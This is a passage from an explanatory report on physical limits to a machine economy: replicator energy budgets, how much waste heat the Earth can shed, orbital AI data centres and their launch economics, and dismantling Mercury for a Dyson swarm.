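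Binder objects that living things reproduce quickly because they do without much of what an economy needs. As *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out, algae do not generate electricity, hold together large, stable structures or move energy over long distances. An alga uses energy where it collects it, so it does not need the power lines and batteries that account for most of the energy required for Binder's long-distance solar grid.

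Very small machines might not share all of biology's weaknesses, but they would still need wires to carry power across a continent and batteries to store it for the night. Binder therefore expects an economy of such machines to take weeks to double its energy supply, much like the solar grid. If the machines could do all their work beside their solar collectors, Binder cannot rule out a doubling time of several days.

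### Limits on microscopic replicators

Robert Freitas, who designed the lunar factory described above, later studied microscopic machines that copy themselves by consuming living matter, a danger often called "grey goo". In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000), he assumed that such machines would use about 100 MJ for each kilogram of material they converted. Nearly all of that energy would end up as heat.

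At that rate, living matter would be a poor fuel. Burning dry plant material releases about 18 MJ per kilogram, so the replicators would have to burn more than five kilograms to make one kilogram of copies. Sunlight would last longer but arrive slowly. Replicators that captured an average of 40 watts per square metre would take 29 days to make one kilogram of copies on each square metre. A layer weighing one gram per square metre could copy itself in about 40 minutes, but the copies would then need fresh ground to collect more light.

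Heat would limit the replicators even if they found enough energy. Freitas calculated that they would need about 20 months to consume the world's living matter if they were to warm the planet by only about 4 °C. Replicators that worked ten times as fast would give off heat ten times as fast, which would make them easier to detect. The estimate depends heavily on the 100 MJ assumption. A design that used a tenth as much energy could finish in about two months with the same warming. The planet's heat limits also apply to large economies of machines of any size.

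### What engineers have built

No machine system in 2026 copies itself from raw materials. The NASA team proposed working toward that goal in four stages. A robot would first assemble a copy of itself from finished parts, then also assemble other useful products. Next it would make the parts from metal bars and sheets, and finally make the metal from soil or ore.

Engineers have completed the first stage in simple forms. In the late 1950s, researchers built small mechanical devices that could join loose pieces into copies of themselves. In 2005, a group at Cornell University demonstrated a robot made of four cubes that built a copy of itself in about two and a half minutes. But people supplied the cubes, each with a motor and electronics already inside, so most of the difficult manufacturing had taken place elsewhere.

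Industrial robots also help make other industrial robots. Freitas and Zachary describe a Japanese factory, which Fujitsu Fanuc planned to open in 1980, where robots would produce robots and other equipment with about 100 human supervisors. Such a factory still buys its chips, steel and many of its components.

The RepRap, a 3D printer that can print its own plastic parts, is a start on the third stage. It cannot print its motors, electronics or metal rods, and a person must assemble it. By 2017, Ellery's group had printed the magnetic cores of electric motors from plastic mixed with iron particles, but had not yet printed any electronics. Ellery expected that a working prototype able to copy itself from prepared materials would take six years. *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* argues that printing both motors and their control electronics would prove that a suitable robotic printer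 could build anything, including itself. Even such a printer would need refined metal and plastic.

Control has been another obstacle. *It's Time for a Self-Reproducing Machine* proposes a 50-kilogram robotic machine shop that would fit in a cubic metre and make its own parts. According to discussion of the proposal, nobody had built one mainly because there was no AI to run it. Machinists constantly deal with small problems, such as worn cutting tools and tangled metal shavings, that conventional robots handle badly. Better AI could remove that obstacle, but the shop would still need steel, chips and electricity.

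## Climate models: how much waste heat the Earth can shed

Nearly all the energy that machines use turns into heat, and the planet can lose that heat only by radiating it into space. One petawatt of heat from fusion or fission, about 48 times current human energy use, would warm the Earth by roughly 0.6 °C before climate feedbacks and perhaps 1.6 °C after them. A machine economy that ran on fusion would therefore become too hot long before it used up the deuterium in the oceans. Solar power also warms the planet, but only by darkening its surface so that it absorbs more sunlight.

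### The planet's energy balance

The Earth absorbs sunlight and gives off infrared radiation. If it absorbs more than it gives off, it warms, and a warmer surface radiates more, until the two are equal again. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, add the heat from human energy use to this balance:

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

- **S** is the sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,361 watts per square metre.
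- **A** is the Earth's albedo, about 0.3.
- **Q** is waste heat, averaged over the whole surface.
- **T** is the average surface temperature, about 288 K (15 °C).
- **σ** is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, that relates temperature to radiation.
- **τ** is the share of the surface's radiation that escapes through the atmosphere. Greenhouse gases lower it. A value of about 0.61 gives the present temperature.

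Absorbed sunlight comes to 238 watts per square metre. Because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, a 1% increase in temperature raises it by about 4%. For small amounts of waste heat, the warming is therefore:

ΔT ≈ T/(1 − A) × Q/S

Each watt per square metre of waste heat warms the planet by 0.3 °C. People use 20.8 TW, or 0.04 watts per square metre over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, which warms the planet by about 0.01 °C. The greenhouse gases people have added trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, 66 times as much heat.

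One petawatt is 1.96 watts per square metre:

288/0.7 × 1.96/1,361 = 0.59 °C

This petawatt is heat, not electricity. Today's nuclear stations turn about a third of their heat into electricity, so a petawatt of electricity from them would release three petawatts of heat and warm the planet by about 1.8 °C. A fusion plant that drove steam turbines would have similar losses.

### What detailed simulations add

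The formula leaves out how warming changes the planet. Warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker land and sea. Climate scientists' best estimate is that doubling carbon dioxide, which traps about 3.7 watts per square metre, would eventually warm the Earth by 3 °C. That is 0.8 °C per watt per square metre, or 2.7 times what the formula gives. If waste heat has the same effect, a petawatt of it would eventually cause 1.6 °C of warming.

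Steiglechner (2018), in *Estimating global warming from anthropogenic heat emissions*, tested waste heat in several models, from a single equation to a simplified simulation of the air, oceans and ice. In these models, today's waste heat warmed the planet by 0.010 to 0.016 °C, and a gradual tenfold increase added 0.1 to 0.2 °C. Scaled proportionally, a petawatt would add 0.6 to 1.3 °C. This is lower than 1.6 °C partly because the oceans were still absorbing heat when the runs ended. The location of the heat also mattered, because heat released near sea ice melted more of it.

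Waste heat is much more concentrated than greenhouse warming. In 2005 it averaged 0.39 watts per square metre over the continental United States and 0.68 over western Europe, according to UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*. *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models* (Flanner, Lawrence and colleagues, 2009) simulated a world where the global average reached 0.19 watts per square metre by 2100. The formula gives only 0.06 °C of global warming for that amount, but parts of the continents warmed by 0.4 to 0.9 °C in the simulation.

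Simulations differ on whether today's waste heat already affects temperatures over large areas. Flanner and colleagues found no significant continental warming from the heat released in 2005, or from the amount they projected for 2040. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropogenic heat release due to energy consumption*, used a different climate model and found that today's heat raised average summer temperatures in Europe by 0.26 °C. Zhang, Cai and Hu (2013), in *Energy consumption and the unexplained winter warming*, argue that heat from populated regions could change temperatures far away by disturbing atmospheric circulation. Effects this small are hard to separate from ordinary weather variation without many repeated runs.

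Balbi and Lingam checked their formula against an earlier simulation by Flanner. For industrial regions that release 1.2 watts per square metre, the formula gave 0.36 °C of warming, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 °C in the simulation. This is a weak test, because the formula describes the whole planet and ignores the wind that carries heat out of a region.

Wind matters even more in cities. Li, Varquez and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems*, recount an 1878 calculation that the heat from London's coal, about 12 watts per square metre, would warm the city's air by 1.2 °C an hour. Rising air and wind carried most of this heat away; otherwise, London would have become far hotter than the countryside within a day.

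Dense city centres release up to several hundred watts of waste heat per square metre. A one-gigawatt data centre on five square kilometres would release 200 watts per square metre, as much as the average sunlight at a good solar site. Wind can spread that heat over a wider area but cannot remove it from the planet.

### Why solar power is different

Sunlight that strikes bare ground mostly turns into heat at once. If a panel turns some of it into electricity first, the same energy becomes heat a little later, usually somewhere else. The panel warms the planet only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam calculate the extra heat as:

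Q = S/4 × f × (A − Aₚ)

Here f is the share of the Earth's surface under panels and Aₚ is the panels' albedo. For panels with an albedo of 0.1 on all land, the result is:

340 × 0.29 × (0.3 − 0.1) ≈ 20 W/m²

That much heat would warm the planet by about 6 °C, compared with 3.5 °C for 6 PW of heat from fusion. The 6 °C figure is much too high, because clouds and air reflect about three-quarters of the sunlight that the Earth sends back to space, and they would still do so above the panels.

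A better estimate starts with the 27 PW of sunlight that reaches land. Land, including the ice sheets, reflects about a quarter of it, so panels that reflect a tenth would absorb an extra 15%. If about 70% of that extra light would otherwise have escaped through the air and clouds, the added heat is:

27 PW × 0.15 × 0.7 ≈ 2.8 PW

This would cause about 1.7 °C of warming before feedbacks and 4.5 °C with feedbacks included. Binder's panels would supply 6 PW of electricity from the same land, so each watt of electricity would add about half a watt of heat.

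Balbi and Lingam conclude that solar power always warms a planet less than the same amount of power from fuel. This follows from their formula, which counts all the light a panel absorbs as useful power. Real panels convert only part of that light, so whether solar power warms the planet less depends on the panels' efficiency and on how reflective the ground beneath them is.

Steiglechner worked through the case of the Sahara, where the sand reflects about 40% of sunlight. Clouds and air weaken the effect of darkening the surface, so covering the sand with perfectly black panels would lower the planet's albedo there by about 0.2. If the panels were 30% efficient, each watt of electricity would add about 0.66 watts of heat. With Binder's overall efficiency of 20%, each watt of electricity would add one watt of heat, or about 0.75 watts if the panels had an albedo of 0.1.

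| Source | Heat added per watt of electricity |
|---|---|
| Coal, nuclear fission or deep geothermal heat | About 3 W |
| Solar panels in the Sahara | 0.75 W |
| Solar panels on average land | 0.5 W |
| Solar panels on the open sea | About 0 |
| Wind, rivers and tides | About 0 |

The solar rows assume panels with 20% efficiency and an albedo of 0.1. Panels at sea add almost no heat because water is already about as dark as they are. Wind turbines add no heat because friction would turn the wind's energy into heat anyway, but very large wind farms could change temperatures by altering how air carries heat around the planet.

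In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) call solar-powered computing thermodynamically safe because it only redirects heat that is already flowing. That is nearly true at sea, but not in a bright desert, where solar panels absorb sunlight that the sand would have reflected.

### Reflecting more sunlight

Owners of solar farms could offset the darkening by making other surfaces brighter. *Thermal emissions and climate change* (2008) estimates that if the collectors are 50% efficient, the brightened area would need to be only about a tenth of the collecting area, depending on the terrain.

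The area of white sheeting needed to offset solar panels depends heavily on the terrain. On grassland with an albedo of 0.2, a panel with an albedo of 0.1 lowers reflection by 0.1, and white sheeting with an albedo of 0.8 raises it by 0.6, so one square kilometre of sheeting would offset six of panels. In the Sahara, where the albedo is 0.4, a panel lowers reflection by 0.3 and sheeting raises it by only 0.4, so the sheeting would have to cover three-quarters as much ground as the panels. The same sheeting would offset more panels if it were laid on darker land elsewhere.

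Solar cells could also reflect the light they cannot use. A cell with a band gap of about 2 eV converts only the more energetic photons, and a mirror behind it could send the rest back towards space. *Thermal emissions and climate change* projects that deploying such cells worldwide would have a net cooling effect by 2100. These cells are less efficient, so they would need more land to produce the same amount of electricity.

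In *Active Amplification of the Terrestrial Albedo to Mitigate Climate Change*, Hamwey estimates that making towns and grassland more reflective could offset up to 0.76 watts per square metre of heating. That would cancel the heat from 390 TW of fuel use, nearly 19 times what people use now. The estimate leaves out climate feedbacks, and a growing solar economy would need much of the same land for panels.

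Larger offsets would have to reflect sunlight before it reached the ground. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the upper atmosphere and shades in space. Cancelling one petawatt of waste heat would require blocking about 0.8% of sunlight, and cancelling ten would require blocking about 8%. The particles fall out of the upper atmosphere within a year or two, so operators would have to keep replacing them. If they stopped, the warming that the particles had offset would return quickly. Blocking sunlight would also reduce the output of solar panels and change rainfall.

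### Whether AI could boil the oceans in 67 years

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate when waste heat would raise the Earth's surface to 100 °C, which they call the Kelvin limit. At 15% growth a year, they get 67 years. The heat needed is:

D = P × [(T₂/T₀)⁴ − 1]

P is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, 121 PW, T₂ is the boiling point of water, 373 K, and T₀ is the starting temperature. Starting from 288 K, it would take 220 PW of waste heat to reach the boiling point, about 10,600 times present energy use. Growth of 15% a year would reach that in 62 years. The published time is slightly longer because it implies a starting temperature of 255 K, the Earth's temperature without a greenhouse effect.

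A much larger problem, here as in their other dates, is that Nachtrieb and Smith apply the growth rate of data centres to all human energy use. Starting from the 55 GW that data centres draw adds about 40 years:

ln(20,800 GW / 55 GW) / 0.15 ≈ 40 years

The surface would then reach boiling point after about a century. Faster growth could cancel this delay. If the electricity use of AI-focused data centres kept growing by 50% a year from 17 GW, it would reach 220 PW in about 40 years. Neither projection is a realistic forecast, because 220 PW is more than all the sunlight the Earth intercepts. Most of that power would have to come from fusion.

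The formula also gives the temperature the planet would eventually reach, not its temperature on that date. Heating all the ocean's water to 100 °C would take more than ten times the waste heat released by then, so the deep ocean would warm more slowly than the surface.

*The Kelvin Limit* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) points out that people would be in danger long before the surface boiled. Balbi and Lingam use two earlier thresholds. The first is rapid warming of about 6 °C, which some ecological models suggest could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide, because species that depend on one another would die out together. The second is a surface temperature of about 330 K, 42 °C above today's average, at which large amounts of water vapour would reach the upper atmosphere. Sunlight would split the vapour there and the hydrogen would escape into space, so the planet would slowly lose its oceans.

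| Warming before feedbacks | Waste heat needed | Years at 15% growth, starting from all energy use | Years at 15% growth, starting from data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 3.4 PW | 34 | 74 |
| 6 °C | 10 PW | 41 | 81 |
| 42 °C | 88 PW | 56 | 95 |
| 85 °C | 220 PW | 62 | 101 |

Feedbacks would bring all these dates forward. The higher rows are especially uncertain, because a planet with that much water vapour in its air could not shed heat as easily as the formula assumes.

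### The claim of a tenth planetary boundary

In 2009 Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed nine planetary boundaries, limits on pressures such as climate change and biodiversity loss that people should stay within to keep the Earth stable. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) propose AI's effect on the planet's heat as a tenth boundary and warn that the Earth will pass a critical threshold in less than 6.5 years.

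Their calculation has three inputs:

- The Earth can warm by another 0.3 °C before it reaches 1.5 °C above preindustrial temperatures.
- Each degree of warming takes 4.76 × 10²³ joules, mostly to heat the upper ocean.
- The Earth absorbs 1.36 watts per square metre more than it gives off, or 2.19 × 10²² joules a year.

Dividing the remaining heat by the yearly gain gives:

(0.3 × 4.76 × 10²³) / (2.19 × 10²²) ≈ 6.5 years

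None of these inputs measures heat from AI. The 1.36 watts per square metre is the Earth's whole energy imbalance, which exists mainly because greenhouse gases trap heat. A later paper, *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026), estimates that all direct human waste heat equals one thirty-sixth of that imbalance. Data centres of all kinds release about 0.0001 watts per square metre, less than a ten-thousandth of the imbalance.

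Zhu and Zhu suggest that rapid AI growth could shorten the 6.5-year countdown to four or five years. They base this on an equation that adds the waste heat of AI to "baseline human waste heat" and sets the total equal to the Earth's energy imbalance. The equation leaves out the greenhouse effect, which causes nearly all of the imbalance. To shorten the countdown that much through waste heat, AI would have to release an average of 200 to 430 TW throughout the period, ten to twenty times the rate at which people use energy now.

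The Earth may well pass 1.5 °C around when Zhu and Zhu predict, since many climate scientists expect it to happen near 2030. The cause would be greenhouse gases, and stopping every data centre's waste heat would make no measurable difference. Their calculation is rough, because it implies warming of 0.46 °C a decade, well above the recent rate of about 0.27 °C. Governments agreed on 1.5 °C as a target, but Zhu and Zhu treat it as the point at which ecosystems collapse irreversibly. The risk of irreversible damage rises as the planet warms, but nobody has shown that collapse begins at that temperature.

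The carbon dioxide from burning fossil fuels to power AI is a climate problem today, but AI's waste heat is not. Zhang and Caldeira calculated in 2015 that the carbon dioxide from burning a fossil fuel traps more heat within two months than the burning released. Over the gas's lifetime in the atmosphere, it traps more than 100,000 times as much.

### Energy use within one or two degrees

The table estimates how much power a machine economy could use before its waste heat warmed the Earth by 1 or 2 °C, on top of any greenhouse warming. The lower figure in each range includes climate feedbacks, assuming 0.8 °C of warming per watt per square metre, and the higher figure leaves them out.

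| Limit on warming | Heat from fuels | Electricity from fuels, at one-third efficiency | Solar electricity, on average land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 0.6–1.7 PW | 0.2–0.6 PW | 1.3–3.6 PW |
| 2 °C | 1.3–3.4 PW | 0.4–1.1 PW | 2.7–6 PW |

The lower figures are the safer guide for an economy that stayed at that size for centuries, because feedbacks would have time to act. The highest solar figure is 6 PW because panels would cover all land at that point. Deserts are a worse place for panels than the average suggests. Panels on the third of the land that is desert could supply about 2 PW, but if all of it were as bright as the Sahara, they would warm the planet by 0.9 °C without feedbacks and 2.4 °C with them.

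The 2 °C limit for fuels is 60 to 160 times present energy use, or about six to seven doublings. Energy use would reach it in about two centuries at the historical growth rate of 2.1% a year, or in six or seven years if it doubled every year. Switching from nuclear electricity to solar panels on average land would allow fewer than three more doublings. After that, the economy would have to stop growing, reflect more sunlight or move its industry off the planet.

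## Space proposals: orbital data centres and the Sun's full output

A machine economy that had reached the Earth's heat limit could keep growing in space, where its waste heat would not warm the planet. Companies' more immediate reason to put AI in orbit is that many sites on the ground wait years for a grid connection. In November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellite radio links, approved a plan by the rocket company SpaceX for up to a million data-centre satellites. The hardware is far behind the plans. Google, for example, has put four of its AI chips into orbit to see how well they survive.

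### What orbit offers

A solar panel facing the Sun above the atmosphere receives 1,361 watts per square metre, while a good site on the ground averages about 200. At 25% efficiency, the panel produces 340 watts per square metre in orbit, while Binder assumes 40 watts on the ground after outdoor losses. Google's 2025 design study for Project Suncatcher, its plan for AI satellites, similarly estimates that a panel could be up to eight times as productive in orbit.

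Near-constant sunlight requires a "dawn-dusk" orbit, which passes close to the poles and follows the line between day and night. The Earth's equatorial bulge turns the plane of this orbit by about one degree a day, so the plane keeps facing the Sun throughout the year. Around one of the solstices, a satellite 1,000 km up in such an orbit would still spend more than ten minutes of each orbit in the Earth's shadow, and a satellite at 600 km about twenty minutes. Operators would need small batteries or would have to pause their computers. Gaalema, Indyk and Staley (2026), in *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels*, do not account for this, because they assume that a satellite at 1,000 km never enters the shadow.

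Orbital data centres also need no land or power lines. These advantages are worth less than the eightfold gain suggests, because land does not limit data centres today and electricity is a small part of their cost. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running one kilowatt of equipment for five years costs about $3,500, less than a tenth of the cost per kilowatt of building an advanced AI site. Avoiding a long wait for power could be worth more than the savings on electricity.

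### Getting rid of heat

On the ground, air and water carry heat away from chips, but a satellite is surrounded by vacuum, an excellent insulator, and can lose heat only by radiating it. News reports nevertheless often describe cooling as easy in orbit because space is cold. Marcia Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, gives this as the reason that orbital data centres need no cooling water.

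A flat radiator gives off heat from both sides. If its temperature is 300 K (27 °C) and its emissivity is 0.9, meaning that it radiates 90% as well as a perfect emitter, each square metre sheds:

2 × 0.9 × (5.67 × 10⁻⁸) × 300⁴ ≈ 830 W

A satellite using 120 kilowatts would need about 145 square metres of radiator, a little over half the area of a tennis court. In practice it would need more, because the radiator also absorbs heat. Gaalema and colleagues calculate that infrared radiation from the Earth adds about 34 watts per square metre to the back of a panel at 600 km. If both sides of the radiator received that much, it would need about 158 square metres. If one side also faced the Sun and absorbed 15% of the light, it would need about 216, so designers try to keep radiators edge-on to the Sun.

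The base case in Turyshev's study is more cautious, allowing 2,500 square metres of radiator and 5,640 square metres of solar panel for each megawatt that reaches the computers. At that rate, a 120-kilowatt satellite would need 300 square metres of radiator and about 680 of panel. In both calculations the radiator is smaller than the solar array, so removing heat adds mass but does not make orbital computing impossible.

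Raising a radiator's temperature from 35 °C to 60 °C reduces the area needed per watt by 27%. But the chips also run hotter, so they leak more current and need a higher voltage. Gaalema and colleagues estimate, by extrapolating from the published specifications of one Nvidia processor, that the same change would increase the energy needed for each unit of AI output by 34%. For the same amount of computing, the radiator would then be almost as large as before, and the solar array would have to be a third larger.

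Their own design spreads the chips across panels, each with solar cells on the front, a chip package in the middle and a radiator on the back. At an altitude of 1,000 km, the radiator would stay at about 22 °C under ideal conditions. It also supports the solar cells, which saves weight. A complete satellite would be 2.2 km long, supply 16 megawatts and weigh 150 tonnes, light enough to launch on one flight of SpaceX's planned larger Starship. The satellite has not been built, and almost every component would have to be developed for it.

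### Radiation, repairs and data links

Fast particles in orbit damage chips gradually and can also flip individual bits. For the Suncatcher study, Google's researchers exposed one of the company's AI chips to a proton beam. The most sensitive part, the high-bandwidth memory, began to behave irregularly after nearly three times the dose that the researchers expect a shielded chip to receive in five years. This result is encouraging about gradual damage, but flipped bits remain a concern for long training runs, where one undetected error can affect all later calculations.

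Technicians can replace a failed processor in a data centre on the ground. Turyshev assumes that no crew will visit the satellites, so operators would have to launch spares and replace whole units. They also could not upgrade the chips in a satellite whose solar panels and radiators still work.

The difficulty of sending data to and from the ground depends on the task. If a short text answer uses 0.05 watt-hours in the processors, a 120-kilowatt satellite could produce about 670 answers a second. At three kilobytes each, these would need a link of only 16 megabits per second, similar to a modest home connection. Video, or the huge data sets used in training, would need far more. Turyshev therefore considers the ratio of the data a task sends over the link to the energy it uses, and finds that general computing for people on the ground could compete only if this ratio is low. Satellites that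 process their own images before sending them down, or that share an existing communications network, look more credible as early uses.

Opinions differ on whether orbit is better for training AI models or for running them. According to Gaalema and colleagues, an industry survey by Vicinanza favours training because it can use constant sunlight and does not require quick replies. Gaalema and colleagues themselves favour running finished models, because training needs processors to stay closely synchronised. To address this, Google proposes flying 81 satellites in a cluster with a radius of one kilometre, so that short laser links could carry data at rates closer to those inside a data centre. The company has tested such a link on a laboratory bench, at 800 gigabits per second in each direction, but has not flown the formation.

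### Hardware in orbit and plans on paper

| Project | Hardware flown by December 2026 | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Suncatcher | One test satellite with four AI chips | Clusters of about 81 satellites |
| SpaceX's Starmind | None shown by the licence | Up to one million satellites |
| Gaalema and colleagues' design | None | 16-megawatt satellites |

SpaceX launched Google's satellite on a Falcon 9 rocket on 1 October 2026, according to *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026). Google built it with the Earth-imaging company Planet to test how the chips cope with launch, radiation and extreme temperatures. *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (Ruwitch and Brumfiel, 2026) describes it as the size of a refrigerator. The start-up Starcloud had already flown an AI chip, launching a satellite with one Nvidia data-centre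 processor in November 2025. These missions can test whether a few chips work in space, but not whether thousands of satellites could work together or pay for themselves.

SpaceX's plan is much larger. The company has requested up to one million satellites at heights of 500 to 2,000 km, connected mainly by lasers, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). In its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), SpaceX argues that they would meet rising demand for AI by using abundant sunlight and radiative cooling. The company calls its design AI1. An illustration in Boucher's *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* (2026) shows large solar arrays and a central radiator, and Szondy's *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (2026) gives the satellites'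 size as 70 to 75 metres.

On 25 November 2026 the FCC approved part of the application, for heights of 500 to 1,002 km, and deferred the rest. SpaceX had asked for an exemption from the usual deployment deadlines, but the licence sets four:

| Deadline (25 November) | Satellites SpaceX must have deployed |
|---|---|
| 2033 | 1 |
| 2035 | 100,000 |
| 2038 | 500,000 |
| 2040 | All the rest |

Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) reports that the licence does not specify whether SpaceX must launch all one million satellites. The two accounts are compatible if the dates limit how long SpaceX can hold the right to launch satellites without using it. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) notes that the approval does not show that any Starmind satellite is operating. EconoTimes also reports that SpaceX's chief executive, Elon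 Musk, expects the company could add about 10 GW of AI capacity on the ground in 2027, six years before it must have its first Starmind satellite in orbit.

If each satellite supplied 120 kilowatts, the full constellation would provide 120 GW, more than twice the average power of all the world's data centres in 2025. SpaceX's application calls the system a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses the full output of its star. The Sun gives off about three thousand trillion times as much power as the constellation would provide.

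The schedule would require a very large number of launches. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, a typical figure in Turyshev's study, each satellite would weigh 4.8 tonnes. Launching the last half-million satellites between the 2038 and 2040 deadlines would then take about 22 flights a day by rockets carrying 150 tonnes each. If the satellites had the same mass per kilowatt as Gaalema and colleagues' design, it would still take about five flights a day.

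### The launch price at which orbit competes

Google's Suncatcher study estimates that launch prices could fall below $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s, and that orbital data centres might then be roughly competitive with those on the ground. Google's researchers divide the cost of launching a satellite by the power it supplies and the years it lasts. At $200 per kilogram, a satellite that weighed 20 kilograms per kilowatt and lasted five years would cost $800 per kilowatt per year to launch. They compare this with the $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt that American data centres spend on power each year. The comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellite, so it shows only that launch could become affordable, not that orbital computing would be cheaper.

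Turyshev includes the building cost. Infrastructure on the ground costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt in this analysis, and an orbital system needs to cost no more. Dividing by the satellite's mass gives the most that an operator could spend on building and launching each kilogram:

$10,000 to $40,000 per kW / 40 kg per kW = $250 to $1,000 per kg

The upper figure favours orbital data centres because $40,000 is close to the price of a whole AI site on the ground, including its computers. Neither figure leaves anything for data links, operations or early failures. Turyshev finds that the Falcon 9's launch price alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times the allowance for building and launching together. These ratios imply a launch price of about $3,400 per kilogram.

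| Satellite mass per kilowatt | Allowance for building and launching, per kilogram |
|---|---|
| 59 kg (Turyshev's heaviest case) | $170–680 |
| 40 kg | $250–1,000 |
| 34 kg (Turyshev's lightest case) | $290–1,200 |
| 9.4 kg (Gaalema and colleagues' design) | $1,100–4,300 |

Mass per kilowatt therefore matters as much as launch price. Cutting a satellite's mass by three-quarters saves as much as cutting the launch price per kilogram by three-quarters, as long as the lighter parts do not cost more to make. The design by Gaalema and colleagues relies for its low mass on very thin solar cells and radiators that nobody has yet manufactured at scale.

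If launch became cheap, the cost of construction would be the next problem. With launch at $200 per kilogram and a satellite of 40 kilograms per kilowatt, the lower allowance leaves $50 per kilogram for construction, about the price per kilogram of an expensive car. The upper allowance leaves $800. Spacecraft have usually cost far more than either to build, although SpaceX has lowered costs by mass-producing its Starlink internet satellites.

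Launch also affects how fast an economy could grow. A Starship burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane, which at 50 MJ per kilogram is about 330 MJ for each kilogram of a 150-tonne payload. A satellite weighing 40 kilograms per kilowatt would take five months to generate as much energy as its launch used, and one weighing 9.4 kilograms per kilowatt would take 36 days. These times exclude the energy used to make the satellite. Binder's proposed solar grid on the ground would generate as much energy as was used to build it in about ten days. Moving solar power into orbit would raise the limit on an economy's size but probably slow its growth, at least until factories in space could build the satellites from lunar or asteroid material.

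### Collisions, re-entry and the night sky

More than 11,000 SpaceX satellites are already in orbit, according to Newsweek. If 1% of a million satellites failed, they would leave about 10,000 large objects that nobody could steer. Dawn-dusk orbits raise the risk of collision because operators all want the same narrow set of paths. A collision produces fragments that can hit other satellites. Air resistance removes debris within a few years at 500 km, but it can take centuries at 1,000 km.

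The risk therefore depends heavily on the height of the orbit. GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) reports that SpaceX still has to give the FCC a disposal plan for satellites above 600 km, a requirement that affects four of the six approved height bands.

Deliberately bringing satellites down also pollutes the atmosphere. If they lasted five years, the full constellation would need 200,000 replacements a year, and 600 to 2,600 tonnes of old satellites would burn up each day, depending on their weight. Natural meteoroids bring in only about 50 tonnes a day and contain much less aluminium. Burning aluminium forms oxide particles that could damage the ozone layer, though atmospheric scientists are still unsure how much. The Secure World Foundation, which studies the sustainable use of space, asked the FCC to assess these effects before approving such constellations.

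Astronomers expect serious harm to their work. Satellites that are always in sunlight can leave bright streaks in telescope images, and dawn-dusk orbits would put many of them overhead at twilight, when astronomers look for asteroids near the Sun. The American Astronomical Society said the FCC's decision would undermine decades of federal investment in observatories. According to Marcia Smith, the FCC ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment are outside its jurisdiction. The satellite companies Kuiper and Viasat also objected over debris and collisions. Both compete with SpaceX and have a commercial interest in the outcome, but the number of satellites makes their concern reasonable.

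### Taking Mercury apart

The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about two billion times what the Earth intercepts. Energy use would have to double about 44 times from its present level to reach that output, or about 36 times from the level that solar panels covering the Earth's land could supply. The usual proposal for capturing the Sun's full output is a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate solar collectors around the Sun, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson.

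In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then researchers at the University of Oxford, described how to build a Dyson swarm with material from Mercury. The swarm would orbit the Sun at about Mercury's distance. A sphere of that radius has an area of 4.2 × 10²² square metres. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over that area, would provide 3.9 kilograms per square metre, enough for an iron sheet half a millimetre thick. Lightweight mirrors would focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells.

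The project would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines would mine the planet, launch the material and make it into collectors, whose power would then speed up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that:

- Collectors turn a third of the sunlight they catch into useful power.
- Lifting material off Mercury takes 9 MJ per kilogram, and a tenth of all the power goes into lifting. The rest goes into mining and processing or is lost.
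- Half of the material can become collectors.
- Five years pass between mining material and having a working collector in orbit.

Under these assumptions, each square metre of collector requires 7.8 kilograms of rock, and each kilogram takes 90 MJ, or about 710 MJ in all. Sunlight at Mercury's distance averages 9,100 watts per square metre, so each square metre of collector delivers about 3,000 watts and produces that much energy in 2.7 days.

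With a payback time of 2.7 days, and if new collectors could start work at once, the swarm would grow at a rate r of 135 a year and double in under two days. The five-year delay τ limits growth far more than the payback time does. With that delay, the equation Binder uses for construction delays, g = r e^(−gτ), gives an actual growth rate g of 0.98 a year, so the swarm would double about every eight months.

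| Change to the assumptions | Energy payback | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 days | 8 months |
| Ten times as much energy per kilogram | 27 days | 13 months |
| Delay of 2.5 years | 2.7 days | 5 months |
| Delay of 10 years | 2.7 days | 15 months |

Doubling the time needed to make and place collectors slows the swarm's growth more than making the process ten times less efficient does. The growth rate would depend mostly on that time, though energy would determine how large the swarm could become.

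Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that machines would finish taking Mercury apart in 31 years, with most of the material leaving in the last four. The equation above gives about 36 years, which is close enough for such rough inputs. Both estimates assume fully automatic mining, refining and manufacturing, starting from equipment that can already copy itself.

### Heat at Mercury and in the swarm

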